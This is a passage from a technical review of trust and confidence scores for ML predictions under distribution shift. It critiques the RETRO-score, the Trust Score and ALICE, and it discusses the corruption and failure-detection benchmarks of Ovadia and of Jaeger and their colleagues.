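The experiments do not compare the RETRO-score with any other score. The obvious comparisons are d1 alone, d2 alone, and the disagreement between several models trained on different samples of the data. Without them, we can't tell whether a correlation of −0.34 on wine is poor or close to the best any score could do. De Bie and colleagues also chose the default β of 0.5 based on their experiments. If these included the same 13 datasets, the results may be a little optimistic.

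The paper reports no confidence intervals. The sampling error of ±0.05 on wine is small, but it accounts only for the choice of test wines. Retraining the neural network from a different random start could change its correlation by more than 0.05.

All 117 results come from ranking tests, so they don't show whether the score would pass a level test. A level test on wine would be hard to interpret, because the error may be no larger on reds than on other whites. If reds got much lower scores, this would show that the score detects unfamiliar wines, but not that it detects larger errors.

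Pearson correlation was the only measure, and a different one might have given different results. *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (2025) reports both Pearson and Spearman correlations between a classifier's trust scores and the position of the true class in the classifier's ranking of classes. Spearman correlation uses the order of the values rather than their size. The trust scores would seem almost useless from the Pearson correlations alone, which were −0.09 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and −0.02 on Places365, a collection of scenes. The Spearman correlations were −0.53 on ImageNet and −0.43 on Places365.

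Feature scaling could matter even more, and de Bie and colleagues do not mention it. If the wine measurements were left in their original units, a 10 mg difference in total sulfur dioxide would affect d1 more than the entire 6.2-percentage-point range of alcohol among whites. Sulphates, the most important input in Cortez and colleagues' best model, would have almost no influence. The RETRO-score on wine would then measure little more than how unusual a wine's sulfur dioxide level is.

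The units of the outcome matter too, because the formula adds d1 to d2. Suppose one wine has a d1 of 0.25 and a d2 of 0.1, and another has a d1 of 0.05 and a d2 of 0.2. Their scores are −0.175 and −0.125, so the prediction for the first looks less trustworthy. If the tasters had graded from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 10, the values of d2 would be 1 and 2, and the scores would be −0.625 and −1.025. The prediction for the second would then look less trustworthy, even though the wines and the quality of the predictions would be the same.

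The researchers released their code as a Python package. Anyone who uses it to repeat the wine experiment should check how it scales the inputs and the outcome, and whether a training case can count as its own neighbor when the package sets the range for rescaling. That would make training scores too high and push more new cases to 0. The source archive is only 4 kB, so checking shouldn't take long. The package's page on the Python Package Index, PyPI's *RETRO-VIZ*, describes it as a method for estimating and explaining "the error in regression problems". This is a stronger claim than the paper's, which distinguishes trustworthiness from correctness.

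### The study with 41 analysts

The full method, RETRO-VIZ, pairs the score with a plot that is meant to show why a prediction is or isn't trustworthy. The plot has a vertical axis for each feature and one for the outcome. A red line shows the new case and blue lines show its nearest neighbors. In one example from store sales, the red and blue lines run close together for every feature, but the predicted sales are far above those of the neighbors, and the rescaled RETRO-score is 0.120. In another example, the new case matches its neighbors on everything, and the score is 0.874.

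De Bie and colleagues tested the plots on 41 data scientists and analysts at a large retailer, using a model that predicts store sales from five inputs. Participants saw three pairs of plots, without the scores, and picked the more trustworthy prediction in each pair. On average 95.1% chose correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

Participants then looked at three single plots and explained in their own words why each prediction did or didn't seem trustworthy:

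| What the plot showed | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Predicted sales far from those of similar stores | 68.3% |
| A case unlike the training data | 82.9% |
| A case and prediction in line with the training data | 75.6% |

The 82.9% is the most relevant figure for distribution shift. It represents 34 of 41 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 69% to 91%, so most analysts could recognize an unfamiliar input from the plot. However, this was one plot with five inputs, and a plot with 11 inputs and many overlapping lines could be harder to read.

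In each pair, participants were marked correct for trusting the prediction with the higher RETRO-score, even if it had the larger error. The 95.1% therefore measures how well their judgments from the plots matched the score. The study had no group working without the plots, so it doesn't show that the plots improve decisions. De Bie and colleagues leave the effect on the combined performance of human and model to future work.

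Of the 41 participants, 87.8% agreed that they could judge from the plot when to trust a prediction, and the same share thought the plot would be useful in operational settings. But only 34.1% agreed that it gave them all the information they needed, and 43.9% disagreed.

It is a little worrying that 63.4% of respondents agreed that the plot shows how accurate the prediction is, while 29.3% disagreed. The plot shows agreement with the training data, which on wine was only weakly related to accuracy for some models. De Bie and colleagues warn that people must use the method cautiously to avoid misplaced trust, and that users need to know that trustworthiness is not correctness. The answers suggest that many users would not realize this without being told.

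### Later work

Ghobrial, Hond and colleagues (2023), in *A Trustworthiness Score to Evaluate DNN Predictions*, criticize both the RETRO-score and the Trust Score. They argue that a score should come from features that people can identify in the prediction itself. In their view, the RETRO-score computes a number first and then looks for features that explain it, and could give misleading results in operation. Their own score, for a system that detects people in images, checks whether other detectors find a face, a hand or legs in the same place. Approving detections with this score rather than with the system's confidence alone improved their precision by about 20%.

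The criticism applies more strongly to images than to data like the wine measurements, where d1 and d2 come from a few named quantities. It also isn't obvious what the equivalent of a face would be for a wine that deserves a 6. Ghobrial and colleagues acknowledge that the neighbor-based scores save the work of choosing features.

*Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions* (2022) gives some support to the general approach, using another neighbor-based measure. It sorted cases into groups by this measure of distrust and computed a regression model's squared error in each group. The error rose with distrust, with similar results for a regularized linear model, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbor model. Group averages can rise smoothly even when individual errors vary widely, so this result is compatible with a correlation of −0.5 or weaker.

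*TrustMix* (2026) addresses some gaps in the RETRO experiments. It combines a trained model with a simpler fallback prediction and shifts toward the fallback as inputs become more unusual. It measures how unusual an input is by Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of each feature and the correlations between them, so changing a feature's units doesn't affect it. The researchers calculated Spearman correlations between this distance and the model's loss, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, for different random seeds. They reported how many were positive and how many were statistically significant. The same checks would show how stable the RETRO-score's wine results are.

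*Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data* (2026) replaces a fixed weight like β with a learned one. The method collects four signals for each case, including Mahalanobis distance and the model's own uncertainty, and trains a set of decision trees to predict the absolute error from them. It then converts the predicted error to a trust score from 0 to 100. This avoids adding quantities in different units. But the trees need cases with known outcomes, and the relationship they learn may not hold after a shift. A combination fitted to errors on white wines could give the wrong weight to distance for reds.

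None of these papers tests the RETRO-score, so the main evidence about it is still the 117 experiments by de Bie and colleagues. Repeating the wine experiment would take little work, since the data and code are public. A repeat that scaled the features, used several random seeds, and tested d1 and d2 as separate baselines would resolve most of the doubts about the existing results.

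## The Trust Score for classifiers and the mixed-image test

The Trust Score, which de Bie and colleagues adapted into the RETRO-score, has a reputation for detecting errors caused by distribution shift. Jiang and colleagues suggested using it to monitor for shift but did not test it on shifted data. The reputation comes mostly from a later experiment by Rajendran and LeVine, in which the Trust Score did only slightly better than a classifier's own confidence.

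### How to compute the score

1. For each training input, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbor in the same class.
2. In each class, drop the fraction α of inputs for which this distance is largest.
3. For a new input, find the distance to the nearest remaining training input of the predicted class.
4. Find the distance to the nearest remaining training input of any other class.
5. Divide the second of these distances by the first.

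If a new input is 1 unit from the predicted class and 3 units from the nearest other class, its score is 3. At a score of 1, the two classes are equally far away. Below 1, another class is closer than the predicted one, which is a warning that the prediction may be wrong. The score has no upper limit.

The first two steps remove isolated training inputs, because a single one can distort the ratio. Suppose someone labeled a photo of a cat as a dog. A new cat photo is 0.5 from the nearest correctly labeled cat, 0.5 from the mislabeled one and 3 from the nearest real dog. The new photo's score is 1 with the mislabeled photo in the data and 6 without it. The mislabeled photo is far from the real dogs, so these steps will probably remove it.

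Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by cross-validation, though they found that neither choice mattered much. The distances can be between raw inputs or between the values in one of a neural network's internal layers. Seldon's *TrustScores*, the documentation for a software implementation, warns that the method may be unsuitable when features have very different scales. The RETRO-score has the same problem with sulfur dioxide. But multiplying every feature by the same number doesn't change the Trust Score, because the number cancels in the division.

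### The guarantee and its assumptions

The guarantee depends on a margin γ and requires enough training data. Ignoring a correction that shrinks as the data grow, the classifier disagrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier if the score is below 1 − γ and agrees with it if the score is above 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.1, these limits are 0.90 and 1.11, and the guarantee doesn't cover scores in between.

Jiang and colleagues assume that most of each class lies near a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the data, and that the fraction scattered as noise is smaller than α. They also assume that each class's density falls off at a reasonable rate around the edge of its dense region. Their most important assumption is that if an input is closer to one class's dense region than to another's by the margin γ, the closer class is more probable. This comes close to assuming that the nearest class is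 usually correct.

Under shift, the last assumption must also hold for the new inputs, and this cannot be checked from the training data in regions where it has no examples. The theorem's Bayes-optimal classifier is the best one for the training distribution and may not be the best after concept shift.

Rajendran and LeVine used generated data with two classes to measure how much class overlap weakens the Trust Score. Its average precision fell from 1.00 with no overlap to 0.530 with complete overlap. A random ordering would do about as well, since its average precision would be close to the classifier's accuracy of 0.535.

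### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five datasets from the UCI repository, using a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression on each. They randomly split each dataset in half, computed the score from one half and evaluated it on the other, and repeated this several times. They then kept only the predictions above each percentile of the score and calculated the share that were correct. They also checked how many of the lowest-scoring predictions were wrong.

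The Trust Score consistently did better than the classifier's confidence. It also beat a ratio of the distances to the two nearest classes, which ignored the classifier's prediction. The gain over confidence was smaller for more accurate models. On a set of handwritten digits, the gain shrank as a neural network trained for longer.

They then tested four larger image datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Network's test accuracy |
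|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 99.07% |
| SVHN | photographed house numbers | 95.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | small color photos in 10 classes | 93.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | small color photos in 100 classes | 70.48% |

Here the Trust Score improved little or not at all on confidence, and Jiang and colleagues call the CIFAR-100 result "essentially a negative result". High accuracy cannot fully explain this, because the CIFAR-100 network was the least accurate of the four and left the most room for improvement.

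*Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020) gives a different reason, which is that distances to nearby points mean less when there are many dimensions. Distances between random points with two independent, normally distributed features have a standard deviation of about 52% of their mean. With 1,000 such features, it is about 2%, so almost every ratio of distances is close to 1. However, Jiang and colleagues saw little difference when they reduced the network's internal values to 20 dimensions. The reduction may have lost information that the score needed.

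None of these experiments involved distribution shift, since the UCI halves were random and the image tests used each dataset's ordinary test set. Some recent work is also motivated by shift but tested without it. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combines a classifier's confidence with a distance score, and its name refers to protecting classifiers from shift. But it used only clean, in-distribution data, and it states that the name should not be taken as a claim that it can detect shift.

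### Inputs far from all the training data

Dividing one distance by the other loses information about how far the input is from the training data as a whole. Suppose there is one feature, all of class A's training inputs are at 0 and all of class B's are at 2. The table shows what happens as a new input moves away from both:

| Position of input | Distance to A | Distance to B | Score if prediction is B | Score if prediction is A |
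|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.60 |
| 13 | 13 | 11 | 1.18 | 0.85 |
| 103 | 103 | 101 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

As an input moves away from the training data, its score approaches 1, whichever class the classifier predicts and however many features there are. This is because the two distances cannot differ by more than the greatest distance between two training inputs. If that greatest distance is 4 and the new input is 100 from the predicted class, the score is between 0.96 and 1.04.

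A remote input therefore gets a middling score. In the last column, where the classifier predicts the more distant class, the score rises as the input gets more remote. Someone who checks the lowest scores first would look at a doubtful prediction at 3 before any prediction at 103. A threshold of 1 might seem natural, because below it another class is closer than the predicted one, but it would let the 1.02 through. The theorem does not help with remote inputs either, because it guarantees nothing for scores in their range.

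The Trust Score could still pass a level test. A group of remote inputs with scores around 1 will lower the average a lot if most ordinary inputs have scores around 3, but only a little if ordinary inputs have scores slightly above 1, as is likely with many dimensions.

*Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018), a survey of classifiers that handle unknown classes, describes a way to use the ratio that avoids part of this problem. The method divides the distance to the nearest class by the distance to the second nearest, and accepts an input only if this ratio is below a threshold. At position 3 the ratio is 0.33, and at 103 it is 0.98, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept the first and reject the second. It would also reject an ordinary input halfway between A and B. To distinguish a remote input from an ambiguous one, a user would need the distance itself as well as the ratio.

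### Tests on foreign images

In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The clothing images had significantly lower Trust Scores than the digits. The network often gave a probability of about 99% to a wrong answer, such as "eight" for a shirt.

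Delaney and colleagues also ran a separate outlier detector. The images it flagged had a lower average Trust Score (0.971) than the others (1.319). But the flagged images' average was still close to 1, as expected from the example above, and the other images' average was not much higher.

They did not measure how well the Trust Score separates the two datasets compared with confidence. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, did this for two networks. The AUROC here is the chance that an image from the network's own dataset has a higher score than a foreign one:

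| Network's own data | Foreign images | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, Trust Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.241 | 0.822 |
| MNIST | Uniform noise | 0.212 | 0.951 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 0.979 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.937 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.961 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.856 | 0.954 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | 0.924 | 0.907 |

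The Trust Score did better than confidence in all four cases with random noise, twice by a very large amount. With real images it did worse in three of the four cases, although the differences were small. The real-image results are more relevant because a deployed classifier is much more likely to be given unfamiliar photographs than pure noise.

The first row also shows that a trust score can have a good AUROC and still fail completely at a particular threshold. A threshold that accepted 95% of the digits also accepted every image of Gaussian noise. This could happen if all the noise images had nearly the same score, higher than the lowest 5% of digits but lower than about 82% of them. Remote inputs with ratios close to 1 would produce this pattern.

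Aigrain and Detyniecki proposed a small network that predicts correctness from the classifier's raw outputs, and it had an AUROC of at least 0.991 on all eight rows. But they trained it on 700 examples from each of the foreign datasets, so its results don't show how well it would detect a kind of foreign image it wasn't trained on.

### The ALICE score

Rajendran and LeVine designed the ALICE score to estimate a classifier's competence, which they define as the probability that its error on an input is below a tolerance δ. The user chooses both the tolerance and the measure of error. If D means that the input is in-distribution, the competence is

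p(error < δ | x) = p(D|x) · p(error < δ | x, D) + p(not D|x) · p(error < δ | x, not D)

The last factor is the probability that the model does well on an out-of-distribution input. Rajendran and LeVine argue that in-distribution training data cannot reveal this, so they set it to zero. They would rather underestimate a good prediction than trust a bad one. The score is then

ALICE = p(D|x) · (sum of p(c|x, D) over every class c that would give an error below δ if it were the true class)

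The method estimates p(D|x) from the values in the network's second-to-last layer. It fits a normal distribution to these values for the training inputs that the network assigns to each class, and measures the new input's Mahalanobis distance to each distribution. It converts each distance to the share of training inputs that are farther away, and uses the highest share as the estimate. It estimates p(c|x, D) with a separate classifier, such as logistic regression, fitted to the same layer's values.

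Suppose p(D|x) is 0.9 and the separate classifier gives probabilities of 0.80 for cat, 0.15 for dog and 0.05 for fox, while the network gives 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose also that error is measured by cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the true class. The error would then be 0.36 for a cat, 1.39 for a dog and 3.00 for a fox. With a tolerance of 1, only the error for cat is within the tolerance, so the score is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72. With a tolerance of 2, the error for dog is too, and the score rises to 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.86.

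ALICE gives a remote input a p(D|x) close to zero, and so a score close to zero whatever the network predicts. This avoids the Trust Score's problem with remote inputs, but correct predictions on unfamiliar inputs get low scores too. If several inputs are farther from every class than all the training inputs, they all get exactly 0, so ALICE cannot rank them.

### The CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixtures

To test the scores under shift, Rajendran and LeVine trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on mixtures of CIFAR-10 photos and SVHN house numbers. They counted every house number as a failure and every CIFAR-10 photo as a success. These are the mean average precisions, from ten trials:

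| Share of CIFAR-10 photos | Confidence | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.458 | 0.518 | 0.868 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.721 | 0.946 |
| 50% | 0.816 | 0.833 | 0.970 |
| 70% | 0.901 | 0.910 | 0.985 |
| 90% | 0.970 | 0.972 | 0.997 |

A random order would score roughly the share in the first column, so the Trust Score's 0.972 in the last row is less impressive than it looks. In that row, the Trust Score covers 72% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 70% for confidence and 97% for ALICE. In the first row, the Trust Score covers 46%, confidence 40% and ALICE 85%.

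Rajendran and LeVine conclude that confidence does poorly on this test, while both ALICE and the Trust Score can estimate competence at all levels of shift. The table doesn't support grouping the Trust Score with ALICE. At 10% CIFAR-10 photos, the Trust Score is 0.060 above confidence and 0.350 below ALICE. Its small advantage over confidence is probably real, since the gap is about 2.8 standard errors if the trials for those two scores were independent.

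Without p(D|x), ALICE's average precision was exactly the share of CIFAR-10 photos in every row. This was inevitable because none of the ten classes the network knows would count as a failure, so the sum in the formula includes all of them and equals 1 for every image. A constant score cannot rank images. The full ALICE score is therefore just p(D|x) in this test. The results show that this way of detecting foreign images works well on house numbers, but the test does not evaluate the rest of ALICE.

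### Foreign inputs and wrong predictions

The mixture test measures how well a score separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 photos, which is different from separating wrong predictions from right ones. No prediction on a house number can be correct, because the network can only output classes such as "cat" or "truck". ALICE assumes zero competence on out-of-distribution inputs, which is true by definition in this test but false in many real shifts. For example, a vision model trained on daytime images may still recognize most pedestrians at night, and a useful trust score would identify the ones it is likely to miss.

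The test also counts a CIFAR-10 photo as a success even when the network misclassifies it. Suppose a test set has 900 house numbers and 100 CIFAR-10 photos, and the network gets 8 of the photos wrong. A score that perfectly identified correct predictions would rank the 92 correctly classified photos first and might scatter the other 8 among the house numbers, giving an average precision of about 0.94. A score that only separated photos from house numbers would get a perfect 1, despite ranking the 8 misclassified photos above every house number.

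The experiment is therefore closer to a level test than to a ranking test on shifted data. To test whether they can use a score to find errors among shifted inputs, researchers need shifted data on which the model is sometimes right.

### The claim in later papers

De Bie and colleagues cite Rajendran and LeVine for the statement that the Trust Score correlates more with errors caused by distribution shift than with other errors. Delaney and colleagues write that trust scores "were previously found to be useful" for monitoring classifiers to detect shifts. They cite Jiang and colleagues, who only suggested this use, and de Bie and colleagues, who tested how well a different score ranks errors.

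The evidence that the Trust Score is worse at finding other errors is also weaker than it seems. Rajendran and LeVine tested the Trust Score on overfitted and underfitted models, mostly measuring error by cross-entropy. ALICE usually did much better than the Trust Score. For an underfitted neural network on handwritten digits, the mean average precision was 0.999 for ALICE, 0.505 for the Trust Score and 0.049 for confidence. For an overfitted one, it was 0.996, 0.768 and 0.532.

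But cross-entropy depends on how much probability the network gives the true class, and the Trust Score uses only the predicted class. Two correct predictions with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.95 have cross-entropies of 1.20 and 0.05, and the Trust Score has no direct way to tell them apart. Rajendran and LeVine also report results where the only question is whether the prediction was right. For a barely trained network with an accuracy of 15.8%, the choice made a large difference:

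| Measure of error | Confidence | Trust Score | ALICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.217 | 0.579 | 0.966 |
| Right or wrong | 0.178 | 0.996 | 0.984 |

On the second measure, the Trust Score is almost perfect at finding errors from underfitting, probably because a nearest-neighbor classifier is very accurate on these digits, so a model that disagrees with one is almost always wrong. In the mixture test with 10% CIFAR-10 photos, the Trust Score reached only 0.518, about the same as a random order. These results are nearly the opposite of the later claim.

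The results on other models are mixed. For a support vector machine with an accuracy of 14.7%, the Trust Score had an average precision of 0.106, compared with 0.983 for ALICE. On CIFAR-100, the Trust Score beat confidence at every stage of training, scoring 0.863 after 100 passes through the data, compared with 0.803 for confidence. The original experiments had a negative result, but this network was less accurate than theirs, at 53.6% compared with 70.48%, so there were more errors to find.

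Another of Rajendran and LeVine's experiments involves distribution shift, although they present it as a test of model uncertainty. They removed 95% of the training photos for five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested the network on the ordinary test set, where all ten classes are equally common. This is label shift, because only the class frequencies differ between training and testing. Unlike the house numbers, the test photos belong to classes the network knows, so its predictions can be right or wrong.

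All the scores did about equally well on the five common classes. On the five rare ones, ALICE still predicted competence accurately, but neither the Trust Score nor confidence did. The Trust Score may have failed because a rare class has so few training photos that a test photo from that class is often far from all of them, and may be closer to a common class. If the network also predicts the common class, the Trust Score will be high even though the prediction is wrong.

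## Confidence scores on corrupted and unfamiliar images

The network could not get any of the foreign images in the mixture test right, but it may be right or wrong about a blurred or noisy photo. Such photos can therefore show whether a score finds errors after a shift, and two large experiments used them. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found that a classifier's confidence becomes less reliable as the images become more corrupted. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) found that more specialized scores still rarely beat the classifier's confidence.

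### Corruption in graded steps

Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on 80 altered copies of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, at five intensities each. A blurred photo of a cat still shows a cat, so the original labels still applied to every altered photo.

Ideally, confidence would fall as much as accuracy does. In an invented example, a classifier is right on 95% of clean photos, and its average confidence is 95%. Blur then lowers its accuracy to 60% and its average confidence to 80%. The score passes a level test because average confidence fell, but average confidence is still 20 points above accuracy, so the calibration error is at least 0.20.

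These are the main methods they compared:

- **Softmax confidence:** This is the classifier's ordinary confidence, named after the function that turns a network's raw outputs into probabilities.
- **Temperature scaling:** This divides the raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. The developer picks the temperature that gives the best probabilities on held-out data from the training distribution.
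- **Dropout:** The network makes many predictions for each image with random parts of it switched off, and the method averages them.
- **Ensemble:** This averages the predictions of 10 networks trained from different random starts.

Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the corruption became more intense. The table shows the spread of calibration error across the 80 corrupted test sets, including the lower and upper quartiles.

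| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

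Temperature scaling removed a smaller share of the calibration error where that error was larger. On CIFAR-10, it removed 61% of the error at the lower quartile but only 38% at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the figures were 46% and 21%. This makes sense, because a temperature that suits clean photos is too low for badly corrupted ones. On a dataset of 37 million online ads, where the researchers induced shift by replacing categories at random, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median error from 0.097 to 0.113.

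Ensembles performed best under heavy corruption, although dropout and temperature scaling had lower errors at CIFAR-10's lower quartile. The advantage doesn't seem to come from size alone, since single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger one, but it still requires training and running all five.

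The evidence for dropout is weaker than Ovadia and colleagues suggest when they write that it consistently did better than temperature scaling on images. On ImageNet, dropout's probabilities were better calibrated, but its predictions were worse overall. Its median Brier score, which is the squared error of the predicted probabilities (lower is better), was 0.754, compared with 0.726 for temperature scaling and 0.733 for plain softmax.

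Results on easy data also failed to carry over to harder data. Variational inference, which learns a distribution for each of the network's weights instead of a single value, was the best method on heavily rotated or shifted MNIST digits, but it was hard to get working on larger datasets such as ImageNet.

### Calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to separate errors from correct predictions. If a classifier is right on 60% of blurred photos and gives every one a confidence of 0.6, it is perfectly calibrated on those photos, but its score can't be used to rank them.

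*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) describes temperature scaling as improving calibration without changing how images rank by confidence. With two classes the ranking stays exactly the same, but with more classes it can change a little. Suppose one image's top class leads a single rival by 4 in raw output, another image's top class leads two rivals by 5 each, and all other classes are far behind. The two images' confidences are 0.982 and 0.987. A temperature of 2 changes them to 0.881 and 0.859, which reverses their order.

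Ovadia and colleagues came closer to a ranking test when they measured accuracy among predictions above a confidence threshold. Ensembles usually did best on this measure too. In a genomics test, they trained networks to recognize 10 classes of bacteria, then added DNA from 60 other classes to the test data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

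### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting errors

Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. It might receive a photo of a meerkat, a house number, or a kind of ape missing from its training data. All three are unfamiliar, but the classifier can still label the ape correctly. A score that detects unfamiliar inputs should be low for all three, while a score that detects errors should be low only for the images the classifier gets wrong.

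In an invented example, a test set has 50 daytime photos and 50 night photos. The classifier is right on 45 of the daytime photos and 35 of the night photos, so it makes 20 errors. Score A ranks every daytime photo above every night photo but orders photos randomly within each group. Score B gives a low value to 10 daytime photos and 14 night photos. These 24 photos include 16 of the 20 errors. Score B gives the other 76 photos the same high value.

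| | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for day against night | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| AUROC for right against wrong | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Errors found by checking the 24 lowest | about 7 | 16 |

Score A detects night photos perfectly, but a reviewer who relied on it would find only seven of the 20 errors. Checking 24 photos at random would find about five.

How well Score A finds errors depends on how much worse the classifier is at night. If the classifier were right on 45 of the night photos, the same as in daytime, Score A's AUROC for errors would be 0.50, no better than chance. If it were wrong on every night photo, the AUROC would be 0.95. In a test with foreign classes, the classifier is always wrong on every foreign image, which is why such a test makes detectors of unfamiliar inputs look good at finding errors.

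### Is detecting unfamiliar inputs a goal in itself?

Developers have good reasons to want a detector like Score A. A developer who has no labeled night photos doesn't know how accurate the classifier is at night, and may not want to rely on its predictions even if most turn out to be correct. Rajendran and LeVine took this view when they set competence to zero for out-of-distribution inputs. An alarm about unfamiliar inputs also prompts the developer to collect new training data, which is useful even while the classifier still performs adequately. Testing such a detector requires knowing only which dataset each image came from.

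Jaeger and colleagues accept this goal for problems such as anomaly detection, where there may be no classifier. They object when a paper's stated goal is to catch a classifier's errors but its experiments test only whether a score can separate two datasets. A score does better on such a test by accepting familiar images, even those the classifier gets wrong. The test also requires a line between familiar and unfamiliar images, and it's hard to say how much blur makes a photo unfamiliar.

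In the example, a system that rejected all the night photos would throw away 35 correct predictions to avoid 15 errors. That could be sensible for a self-driving car but wasteful for a photo album. The choice depends on how much harm an error would do, so a paper should state its goal and test for it.

### Testing scores on errors from every cause

Jaeger and colleagues argue that users need protection from all of a classifier's errors, whatever causes them. At the time, separate research communities worked on errors in ordinary test data, on foreign images and on the quality of predicted probabilities. They used different measures and rarely compared their methods with each other's. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all of them on the same data:

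| Kind of test | Example | Can the prediction be right? |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | ordinary test images | yes |
| Corruption | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos with 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities | yes |
| New sub-class | tissue images from a new hospital, or unseen types of a known category | yes |
| New class, similar images | CIFAR-100 photos shown to a CIFAR-10 network | no |
| New class, different images | house numbers shown to a CIFAR-10 network | no |

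The new-class tests left out familiar images that the network misclassified. This avoids the flaw in the CIFAR-10 and SVHN mixtures, where such images counted as successes.

Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. They chose it over AUROC because some methods change how the classifier trains, and so change which errors it makes. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. For example, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the true class, had a better AUROC on CIFAR-100 than the confidence from dropout. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its area was lower, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

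### Softmax confidence and specialized scores

No specialized method beat softmax confidence across the whole range of tests. The clearest comparison is with Mahalanobis distance, then a leading way to detect foreign images. Both scores used a vision transformer, a type of network that the researchers had pretrained on ImageNet. These are the areas multiplied by 1,000 (lower is better):

| Test | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
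|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary test photos | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 9.77 | 16.0 |
| Tissue images, new hospital | 62.5 | 95.1 |
| ImageNet categories, unseen sub-classes | 105 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 network, photos from TinyImageNet | 208 | 185 |
| CIFAR-10 network, house numbers | 404 | 410 |
| House-number network, CIFAR-10 photos | 52.7 | 48.8 |

Mahalanobis distance did worse on all four tests where the classifier could be right and better on two of the three where it couldn't, as one would expect from the day and night example.

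The areas in the new-class tests are large mostly because of how many foreign images there were. If a share e of the predictions are wrong, the minimum area, which only a perfect score reaches, is e + (1 − e) · ln(1 − e). House numbers made up about three-quarters of the images in their test, so the minimum is about 397, and both scores were close to it. For the TinyImageNet photos the minimum is about 175. Softmax confidence was 33 above it and Mahalanobis distance only 10.

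The result on house numbers also differs from Rajendran and LeVine's, whose distance-based score did far better than confidence on the same pair of datasets. The results probably differ because the pretrained transformer is a much stronger network than theirs.

Jaeger and colleagues tested three other specialized methods, including ConfidNet, on older convolutional networks. On wildlife photos without shift, all three did worse than softmax confidence, with areas of 96, 101 and 143 compared with 62 (smaller is better). ConfidNet did better than softmax confidence on the tissue images from a new hospital (132 against 143), but results on that dataset varied a lot between training runs.

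The finding has some limits. Jaeger and colleagues count both plain softmax and its dropout version as baselines, and which did better depended on the network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, dropout lowered the area from 93 to 81 for the convolutional network but raised it from 10 to 18 for the transformer. On tissue images from the new hospital, it raised the transformer's area from 62.5 to 304. Developers have to pick one version in advance, so the better of the two is a stronger baseline than they could rely on having. Jaeger and colleagues also did not test the Trust Score or the ensembles that did best in Ovadia and colleagues' study.

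Earlier papers may have made softmax confidence look worse than it is. When probabilities are very close to 1, rounding can make them all exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank those predictions. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with the usual 32-bit ones and 0.69 with 16-bit ones. A new method could therefore beat 32-bit softmax confidence without containing any better information about errors.

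A threshold can also fail under shift. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 that should have kept the error rate among accepted predictions below 15%. The thresholds met this target on ordinary test photos, but the error rate exceeded 15% on corrupted ones.

### Criticism of the risk-coverage measure

Two years later, Traub and colleagues, including three of the four researchers behind the 2022 study, argued against the measure that study had recommended. They reran its benchmark with a different measure, which also changed how the methods ranked under distribution shift.

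*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives a formula for the weight the original measure puts on confident errors. Each error counts in proportion to −ln(s), where s is the share of predictions with a higher score. An error has a weight of 4.6 if 1% of predictions score higher, 0.69 if 50% do and 0.11 if 90% do.

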